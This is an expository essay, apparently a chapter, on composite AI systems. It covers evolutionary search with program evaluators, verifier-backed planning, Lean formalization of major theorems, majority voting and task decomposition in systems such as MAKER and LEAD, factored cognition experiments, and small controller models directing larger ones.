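*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, tested what the evolutionary loop adds. It ran one fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with the full method, with a simpler form of evolution, and with no evolution, which meant sending the same starting prompt repeatedly. The evaluator was available in all three cases. For packing 32 circles into a square, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the simpler form of evolution matched the full method but needed more than twice as many evaluations.

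A good loop can make up for much of a model's weakness. On one problem in analysis, where the aim is the lowest possible bound, AlphaEvolve reached 1.50316. ThetaEvolve, a later system with a model of only 8 billion parameters, reached 1.50313. CodeEvolve did better on this problem with the small Qwen model (1.51343) than with Google's Gemini 2.5 models (1.55438). These are single best results, so luck may explain some of the differences.

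An evaluator only scores ideas, so they have to come from elsewhere. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested whether searching the research literature would help. In a task of predicting molecular properties, evolution from the model's own knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, and adding the literature search raised it to 0.815. The paper describes progress without the search as limited, which fits this result but not the one for circle packing. There, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without the search and to 2.981 with it, so evolution alone produced about 90 per cent of the gain.

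People also supply ideas through the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. If an evaluator omits a constraint, the search will probably find programs that violate it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that the user typically provides the evaluator, so the person who wants the answer usually does this work.

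### Whether models can plan and check their own work

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves, but are useful as sources of approximate knowledge and candidate plans. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model writes a plan, and a set of critics checks, for example, whether each action is possible at its point in the plan and whether the plan reaches its goal. The harness sends any problems they find back to the model, which tries again. If the critics for the hard constraints are sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks one, every plan the system outputs will satisfy those constraints, though the system may fail to output any plan.

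Kambhampati also offered an explanation for earlier reports that models could plan. As *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) summarizes it, some of that work used tasks whose steps don't interfere with each other. In other cases, a person acted as the verifier by prompting the model until a plan looked acceptable.

His team's tests with GPT-4 support the view that the loop helps, but also show its limits. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. When the team replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved only about 10 per cent. The logic of the problems and the checker were the same in both cases, but the model proposed useful plans less often, and the checker could not make up for that.

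Later results have weakened the claim that models cannot plan. In September 2024, Kambhampati's own group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, without an external checker. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary block problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones, though it did much worse on longer plans.

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad support the same conclusion. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which rely on formal checking, solved four of the six problems but took much longer than human contestants are allowed. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of six within the human time limits. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, says the model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex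 math problems* (2025), another OpenAI researcher said very little olympiad-specific work had gone into the model.

A defender of Kambhampati's view can answer that developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, so the model's weights retain the benefit of the verifier's checks after training. This is a reasonable explanation of where the ability may come from, but a defender who offers it concedes that the finished model can plan without a verifier.

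Kambhampati's claim about verification has held up better. In February 2026, OpenAI shared its model's attempts at ten research problems, and its *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five had a high chance of being correct. The company had also thought the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, until outside mathematicians examined it. Neither the model nor OpenAI's staff had caught the error.

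The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to programs that follow explicit rules. In this view, AlphaGeometry succeeded because it was a hybrid, and people who credit only the language model overlook half of the system. The ablations support him on AlphaGeometry, since the symbolic engine solved 14 problems without the language model. The 2025 olympiad result is harder to explain this way, because the model had no symbolic program to call while it worked.

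Others object to hybrids on principle. Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods using ever more computation eventually beat systems built on people's ideas about thinking. Brooker sees no conflict, because a solver or an interpreter contains knowledge about computing and no theory of how people think. Amazon sells a hybrid checking service in which a language model extracts rules from documents and facts from a chatbot's answer, and a logic solver tests whether they are consistent. The solver is exact, but if the model extracts a rule wrongly, the solver checks the answer against the wrong rule.

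### Axiom's proof of the enormous theorem

Research mathematics in 2026 is a harder test of these arguments because much of it has an almost perfect verifier. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, October 2026) announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

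*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the formalization follows the first human proof and that the team gave the agents a blueprint of it at the start, so the agents didn't have to discover the main argument. But a project of this size is very sensitive to errors. The finished work has 2.05 million declarations, such as definitions and lemmas. If unaided agents got one in 10,000 wrong, about 200 would be wrong. Even at one in a million, the chance of having no errors would be only about 13 per cent. Lean rejects faulty steps as they arise, so the agents can build on earlier work without passing on its mistakes. This checking arguably did more than provide assurance, since the agents could hardly have finished a correct proof of this length without it.

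The work exposed 34 notable departures from the published record, the most serious in a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Lean can reject a faulty argument but could not supply the missing mathematics, so the agents or the staff had to find another argument.

Two other projects show how much results depend on the parts of the system other than the proof checker. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a Meta paper from May 2026, which claimed to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks, was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that experts accepted. Both teams had a proof checker, so the difference probably came partly from the models and partly from the harness. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's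 Last Theorem*, the agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform with a shared map of theorem statements, which they used to decide what to prove next.

Even a perfect proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example. A natural way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though no valid proof of it can exist.

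Checking Axiom's statement is much harder, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Xena reported no known claims that anyone had checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But the proof could still succeed if a definition let in too many groups, so it doesn't replace human checking. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's formalizations.

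### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, as much computation as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

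A single prompt can still start a composite system. Scientific American describes another prompt, published by OpenAI, that instructed the model to delegate work to up to 64 agents in parallel. Leech and colleagues think the October results used too little computation to have come from the huge swarms of agents that OpenAI had used before.

About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not explained what Lean did. The model might have written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or revised it repeatedly in response to Lean. Marcus wrote that the system could be a real step toward general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where programs can check the answers.

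The release suggests that Lean was mostly used after the proofs had been generated. More than half of the papers had no Lean proof at release, and OpenAI promised to add formalizations as it obtained them. If the system had used Lean to decide which complete proofs to keep, every paper should have had one. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments and that staff helped to formalize them.

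Without Lean as a filter, something else had to separate the successes from roughly 3,600 failures. If that process had let through 1 per cent of the failures, about 36 of the published results would be wrong. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. So either the model and OpenAI's staff were much better at recognizing a bad proof than they were in February, or readers have not yet found many of the errors. All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code, but this is weak evidence that checking helps, because three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

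For the papers that have them, complete Lean proofs are very valuable because they give mathematicians a reason to accept a result before they can follow the argument. One of these papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies, under a widely held assumption, that for many optimization problems no fast method can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Lean's assurance is strongest when the statement being proved is short. Another paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses a standard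 definition.

The competence in these cases seems to belong mainly to the model, at least while it is working. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experts in formal proof, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally. Lean may still have contributed during training, as Marcus suspects, and OpenAI's announcement does not settle whether it did. A useful test would be to give the same model hard problems in a field where no program can check the answers, and have human experts mark its work.

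## Splitting a task into small steps and voting on each

Many tasks have no program that can check an answer. A composite system can still ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common reply. This works best when the question is short, so some designers split a long task into small steps and hold a vote on each. The mathematics of voting is older than language models, and each classical result depends on a condition that language models can fail to meet.

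### Juries, circuits and weak learners

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what people now call the jury theorem. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of them right, and each member independently picks the right one with probability p. If p is above one half, adding members makes a right majority more likely, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the chance that at least two of three voters are right is

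0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and vote independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35 per cent of the time, and larger groups do even worse. The benefit of voting depends just as much on independence. If all 101 voters copy their opinion from a newspaper that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time.

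The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures printed in 1956, used majority votes to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. The basic part has three inputs and outputs whatever most of them carry, but it malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is then wrong with probability

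ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A designer can build three copies of a circuit, take the majority of their outputs and repeat this at every later stage. If ε, the probability that a component fails, is below 1/6, the error rate settles slightly above ε. For example, it settles at about 10 per cent when ε is 8 per cent. If ε is 1/6 or more, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. The 1/6 limit applies to the most favourable wiring, and von Neumann's proof for circuits in general requires ε below 0.73 per cent.

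The last vote can fail too, so a circuit of this kind is never more reliable than its final part. To get past this limit, von Neumann sent each message along a bundle of wires. The message counts as a "yes" if at least 93 per cent of the wires are on and as a "no" if at most 7 per cent are. If the parts fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time, and a bundle of 20,000 less than once in 10^18. The wires are shuffled between stages, because errors from one source would otherwise stay together and stop cancelling out. The method starts with a circuit designed as if its parts were perfect, so the redundancy protects a design that somebody already has.

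A weak learner is a program that studies labelled examples and produces a rule only slightly better than guessing. Running it many times and taking a majority vote doesn't generally help, because the rules may all fail on the same cases. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) proved that combining three rules does help if each is trained on a different selection of examples. The first rule is trained on ordinary examples. The second is trained on a selection that the first classifies correctly only half the time, so it has to use information the first one missed. The third is trained on examples where the first two disagree, and then all three vote.

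If each rule has error a on the examples it was given, the vote has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³, the same expression as for three independent inputs in von Neumann's circuit. An error of 40 per cent falls to about 35 per cent. Applying the procedure again to its own results reduces the error to about 10 per cent after four rounds, with up to 81 weak rules. Computer scientists call this boosting. It requires correctly labelled examples and a learner that does better than guessing on every possible selection of them, including one made up entirely of hard cases. Sending a language model the same question repeatedly is closer to the plain repetition that fails than to Schapire's method.

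### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, the system that completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi. MAKER calls the model separately for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. It receives no other history, so a long record of earlier moves can't confuse it.

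The harness repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if the move and the new position both match exactly. The harness then puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

Before counting votes, the harness discards replies that exceed a set number of tokens or break the required format, for instance by listing a position with a disk missing. Developers often write code to repair such replies, but Meyerson and colleagues had found in early trials that a model that breaks the format has often made reasoning errors too. In one long reply, the model listed disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It counted three legal moves instead of the one specified in the instructions, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

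### How large a lead is enough

The success formula follows from a short argument. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to a single wrong answer. Each vote then goes to the right answer with probability p and to the wrong one with probability 1 − p. In any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning, there are k more right votes than wrong ones. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the original sequence is more probable than the reversed one by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. This factor is the same for every sequence, so it is also the ratio between the two answers' overall chances of winning. One of them wins eventually, so the right answer wins with probability

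1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A task with s steps succeeds only if every vote comes out right. If errors on different steps are independent, the probability of that is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table works this out for a million steps and a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong result on one step | Chance that all million steps are right |
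|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10^4365 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 1 in 10^44 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36 per cent |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99 per cent |

Raising k by one makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In other words, k grows with the logarithm of s. The right answer's lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average, so a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) replies. If each reply costs c, the whole task costs about

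c · s · k / (2p − 1)

and because k grows as ln s, the total grows as s ln s. The replies for one step can run in parallel, which leaves the running time roughly proportional to s.

The first of von Neumann's methods roughly tripled the number of parts for each further operation in a chain, so 160 operations in a row would have needed about 10^76 parts. MAKER avoids this because ordinary software counts its votes and practically never miscounts, while the vote counters in von Neumann's circuits failed as often as the other parts.

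The formula also explains why MAKER makes only one move per call. If a reply covered 1,000 moves, two replies would agree only if all 1,000 moves matched. At p = 0.99, the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on randomly chosen steps, for which they could work out the right move in advance. Small models without long reasoning made about as few errors as reasoning models, so the team compared them on price. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano had the cheapest tokens, but GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the team chose GPT-4.1-mini because its hosting service was more dependable, which matters when a run needs millions of calls.

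The target was a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run, which required k = 3. With short replies, errors occurred on the order of once in 1,000 steps. At exactly one error in 1,000 steps, the formula gives about a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run for k = 2 and a 99.9 per cent chance for k = 3.

With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly. Most steps needed only the first three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially with each further round.

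One step took 18 votes. In the two wrong replies that the paper prints for it, the model read the third peg upside down and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was really disk 2. Both replies therefore put disk 13 on that peg, but one wrote it at the start of the list of disks and the other at the end, so the harness counted them as different answers. This split the votes for the wrong move, which made it easier for the right answer to win. Extra samples taken afterwards confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing.

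A shared misreading of this kind is a correlated error, and the formula leaves such errors out. Before the full run, the team compared two sets of answers to the same 10,000 steps and found no step that was wrong in both. However, at about one error per 1,000 steps, each set would contain only around ten errors, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. In the full run, if errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. There were many more such steps when the team included long replies and repaired malformed ones.

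Discarding those replies brought the number down but had much less effect on the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, but they were too rare to change the average much. The filter helped mainly by removing cases in which several votes would have failed together.

### What people supplied

Each prompt included a complete method for solving the puzzle. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model only had to read the top disk on each peg, compare a few numbers and write out the new position. People also decided that one move should count as one step, how to write down a position, and what a valid reply looks like. So the small model carried out a plan that people had made, the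 same division of labour as in von Neumann's recipe.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They separate insight from execution and test only execution. They also report that when they gave models no method, the models suggested the one in the prompt most often, so a model could probably have written that part of the prompt itself. They concede that a short program solves the puzzle, but they use it because every move has to be right, which makes it a strict test of reliability.

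Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that a single agent could not have produced. The result is good evidence for the modest claim that a whole can do what none of its parts can, since no single call could have written a million correct moves. It is weaker evidence that capable systems can consist of weak parts. GPT-4.1-mini was right about 999 times in 1,000 at the single step it had to do, so it was a strong part for this task. Voting made each step almost certain to be correct, but the system still can't do anything besides this puzzle.

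Voting works only if the right answer is the model's most likely reply, whereas a verifier can pick out a right answer that the model rarely gives. Voting can still work when the model is right less than half the time, as long as the wrong replies are spread over many answers and none of these is more common than the right one.

### Steps that a vote gets wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows what happens when this condition fails. It uses Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from Apple's study, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, far fewer than MAKER's million. As in MAKER, the model had a winning strategy in its prompt and made one move per call, and the first answer to lead by three votes won.

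On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had an error rate of at most 8 per cent on every step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but once n reached 12 it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. GPT-5.2 had steps like this at n = 15. These steps are hard to see in an average error rate, but a single one can make the whole run fail, because the next call starts from whatever position won the vote and no later call can go back.

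More votes make an error more likely at such a step, as in Condorcet's jury theorem when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each vote has a 40 per cent chance of going to the right move and otherwise goes to a single wrong move. By the formula above, the right move wins 23 per cent of the time with k = 3 and less than 2 per cent with k = 10.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context. The harness first samples several independent single moves and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model generate the next eight moves at once, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and counts votes for the current move across these longer replies. A wrong move sometimes leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, so the model can detect and correct the mistake within the same reply. With LEAD, o4-mini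 solved puzzles up to n = 13, while voting on isolated moves failed beyond n = 11. LEAD still misses an error if the model makes the same mistake every time, because the answers all agree and the longer check never runs.

These results also suggest that smaller steps are not always better. When neither method used voting, GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it wrote as many moves as it could per call and then restarted from the latest position. A correct first move seemed to help it get the following moves right, including some that it got wrong when given them alone.

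Different models mostly failed on different steps. Pushkin and Abbé infer that a mixture of models might vote better than copies of one. A mixture would make the method more like boosting, which combines rules designed to have different weaknesses. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, also to make the errors differ.

### Systems that find their own steps

A stronger test of the approach would have the system work out the steps itself. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on a small scale with multiplication. The model proposes ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the answers, and other calls to the same model vote on the proposals. The system splits the parts again in the same way, down to a fixed depth, then solves the smallest ones and combines the results, with further votes along the way. Using GPT-4.1-mini for every role,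 the system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95 per cent of six-digit problems right when the votes were large enough.

In this experiment the model did find the decomposition, but long multiplication is among the most widely taught procedures, so the model had certainly seen ways to split it up. The experiment doesn't show that a small model can find the steps for a problem nobody has explained to it.

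Open-ended work also makes voting harder, since two good paragraphs or plans almost never match word for word. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) deals with this by splitting a task into units that can be checked independently and for which several agents will produce comparable outputs. This probably works much better for extracting figures from an invoice than for deciding what a report should argue.

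*OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a harness that splits open-ended tasks itself, though much more coarsely than MAKER. With the language model GLM-5.2, it divided most of 104 tasks into two to four subtasks and left 16 whole. Tasks with five subtasks took 156 tool calls on average, or about 31 per subtask, so each subtask was still substantial. The harness checks and repairs its work instead of voting on every step. Tasks with more subtasks also took longer, which suggests that the harness split harder tasks into more parts, but this doesn't show that splitting them improved the results.

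It is unclear how finely to split a task, even when people choose the steps. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a tax decision into five required subtasks and varies how many workers share them, without assuming that more workers are better. It also distinguishes the accuracy of the whole case from the product of the five success rates, which are equal only if errors are independent. If each subtask succeeds 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, 77 per cent of cases are fully correct. If all the errors fall in the same difficult cases, 95 per cent are. Correlated errors across steps can therefore raise a system's overall accuracy, even though correlated errors among votes on the same step make voting less effective.

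The theoretical paper *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of its principle that checks at each stage can keep a long chain of work reliable. It adds that the match is only structural, because its theorems cover checks that never approve a false result, but a vote can. The paper also leaves general debate between language models outside its basic theory, because a debater can be persuasive and wrong.

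Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no useful decomposition, or none that anyone could find in practice. They point out that every computation by a language model consists of simple operations on a chip, and they hope that some level between those operations and the whole problem can be described in words. The first point is true, but it shows only that small steps exist, and a person or a model still has to find them.

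### People who each see a fragment

Before language models were good enough for such experiments, the research organization Ought tried them with people. Its *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and can delegate in turn. Factored cognition means breaking thinking down into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought wanted to know which problems people could solve together if none of them knew the big picture.

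In one of its experiments, Relay Programming, people took turns on mathematical programming puzzles, each working for about ten minutes before passing the puzzle on. The groups found the puzzles hard. An observer drew no general conclusion, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty. One participant remembered sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading what others had tried. This participant made the most progress when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle.

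Ought (2020) later ran a more controlled experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of this argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

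The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the full argument split among judges, the best setting accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Ought chose that setting after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence, and with other reasonable settings only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. A version with a single step of quotations did almost as well, accepting nine true claims and two false ones, so the experiment doesn't show that further splitting helped.

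Combining the judges' opinions also helped less than the jury theorem might suggest. Judges disagreed widely, but they also leaned the same way. On most steps their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the expert considered the claim false. Averaging can't remove an error that most judges share. The best setting for the full argument in effect used the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step instead of the majority view.

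Some claims were hard to split because the evidence was spread across the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The full review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one of the characters was a college graduate, but the second expert couldn't fit the scattered clues into a quotation of 200 characters. Judges also overlooked missing evidence. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting, they didn't notice that the quotations gave no support for part of the claim, and it is hard to show that evidence is missing by quoting the text.

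True claims failed for similar reasons. A reviewer can make it clear over two paragraphs of description that a film is good or innovative without ever stating it, and no single sentence may be strong evidence. Ought expected larger arguments with more steps to capture more of this evidence, but the experiment didn't test that. There is no need to split up a film review today, since a language model can read the whole text at once. The difficulty remains for material too long for any context window, such as the collections of books Ought hoped to evaluate one day.

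## Controllers that direct other models and tools

In MAKER and in Ought's experiments, people decided beforehand how to divide the work. In many composite systems, a controller decides this during the work, and it may direct models far stronger than itself. How simple can the controller be?

### Removing parts until the system stops working

One thought experiment takes a working composite system and removes modules such as the search engine, the calculator and the memory one at a time. The smallest core that still works is a "dumb kernel", which has few abilities of its own and gets the rest from its tools. It might be a small planner, or little more than a loop that passes data from one module to the next. If a kernel well below human level could run a system that performs at human level, intelligence would seem to come mostly from how the parts are combined.

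The answer depends on the order in which parts are removed. If a system contains a strong model and a weak one, and either can choose the tools, the kernel is whichever model remains after the other is removed. The answer also depends on what counts as a tool, because a very simple kernel is enough if one of its tools is a frontier model.

A very small set of rules is enough to control any computation. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans proved that a language model with an external memory and a simple loop can compute anything that any computer can. The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each internal state and each symbol the machine might read, a fixed table lists what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description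 of that machine. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has at most 30 entries. The external memory held the tape, and the model only had to respond correctly to a short, fixed list of prompts.

A printed table with 30 rows could replace the language model and the system would still be universal, so the theorem is mainly about the memory and the loop. Someone also has to write the program on the tape, and the proof gives no reason to think the model could write it. The model's errors would also build up over a long computation, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. A useful controller has to work out what to do next on tasks nobody has written a program for.

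### Four ways to decide what happens next

Suppose a company wants to know which of its 300 supplier contracts allow a price rise next year. In a fixed workflow, people write the steps as ordinary code. The code sends each contract to a language model with the same question, checks that the clause the model quotes appears in the contract, and sends the answers back to the model for a summary. This workflow costs little to run and is predictable, but it can't adapt if 40 of the contracts refer to a separate price list that nobody anticipated.

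A router like the one in MRKL could send standard contracts to a cheap model and unusual ones to an expensive model. A simple router picks a model only once per request, so it has to estimate how hard a contract is before any model has worked on it.

Routing gets harder as the number of options grows. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studied a similar choice, in which one model selects from a library of skills. Selection got markedly worse beyond a certain library size, mainly because skills resembled each other and less because of their number alone. Choosing a category first and then a skill within it helped. In the same study, one model with a skill library could perform nearly as well as a multi-agent system while using far fewer tokens.

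A lead model with subagents can change its plan during the work. The lead divides the task and writes a brief for each subagent. A subagent is another model call, or a series of them, with its own context window. The subagents read the contracts and return short reports, and the lead decides whether to start a second round, for instance to find the missing price list. The lead doesn't have to read all 300 contracts, but it can't use a detail that a subagent left out of its report.

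In 2025 Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab at MIT proposed recursive language models, which call other models from code they write. The harness stores the long input as a variable in a code interpreter and gives the main model only the question. The model can print parts of the variable, search it, and write code that sends selected pieces to further model calls. For the contracts, it might write a loop that makes 300 calls and then filter the results in Python. The researchers reported that the method handles inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model's context window. Two lines of code can start thousands of calls, whereas a lead model has to write out every brief as text. But a badly worded question in the loop affects every call.

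### Small models in charge of large ones

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong tested whether a small model can direct larger ones. They trained Orchestrator, a controller with 8 billion parameters, from the open model Qwen3-8B. It can take up to 50 turns on a task, and its tools include web search, a code interpreter and other models, from small mathematics models to GPT-5. The team used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed and use of the tools the user preferred. They also varied the available tools and their prices during training so that Orchestrator would not depend on a fixed set.

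The table shows scores on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard questions from many fields; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in customer service. "Basic tools" are search, code and functions for particular fields. Costs are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
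| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Basic tools and model pool, directed by Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| The same, directed by GPT-5 | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| The same, directed by Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| The same, directed by Orchestrator | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

The last four rows differ only in the controller. Access to the pool raised the untrained Qwen3-8B by 26 points on HLE, and training it as a controller added another 6.5. A weak controller can do quite well by passing questions to the strongest model available. The untrained model relied heavily on GPT-5, so most of the 26 points probably reflect GPT-5's ability.

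GPT-5 was a poor controller. It scored lower on HLE when directing the pool than it did with no tools (23.4), because it passed most of its work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. A model's ability to answer questions is thus a bad guide to how well it delegates them. Orchestrator beat GPT-5 with basic tools by only 2 to 2.5 points on each benchmark, but cost less than a third as much.

Su and colleagues also replaced the pool with models that Orchestrator had not been trained with. The new pool included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Orchestrator was still the best of the seven controllers compared, but its HLE score fell to 22.0 and its τ²-Bench score to 48.8. Opus with basic tools scored 19.8 and 46.0. In both pools, the composite system did slightly better than a leading model from the pool with basic tools, and its scores depended mostly on how good the pool's models were.

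In *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, the controller is a model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the conversation so far and selects a model and a role for the next turn. The system discards any text the controller generates. Instead, a small added layer, the head, turns the controller's internal representation of the conversation into ten scores, seven for the models in the pool, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three for the roles. The chosen model acts as a thinker, worker or verifier. A thinker plans, a worker carries out steps, and a verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

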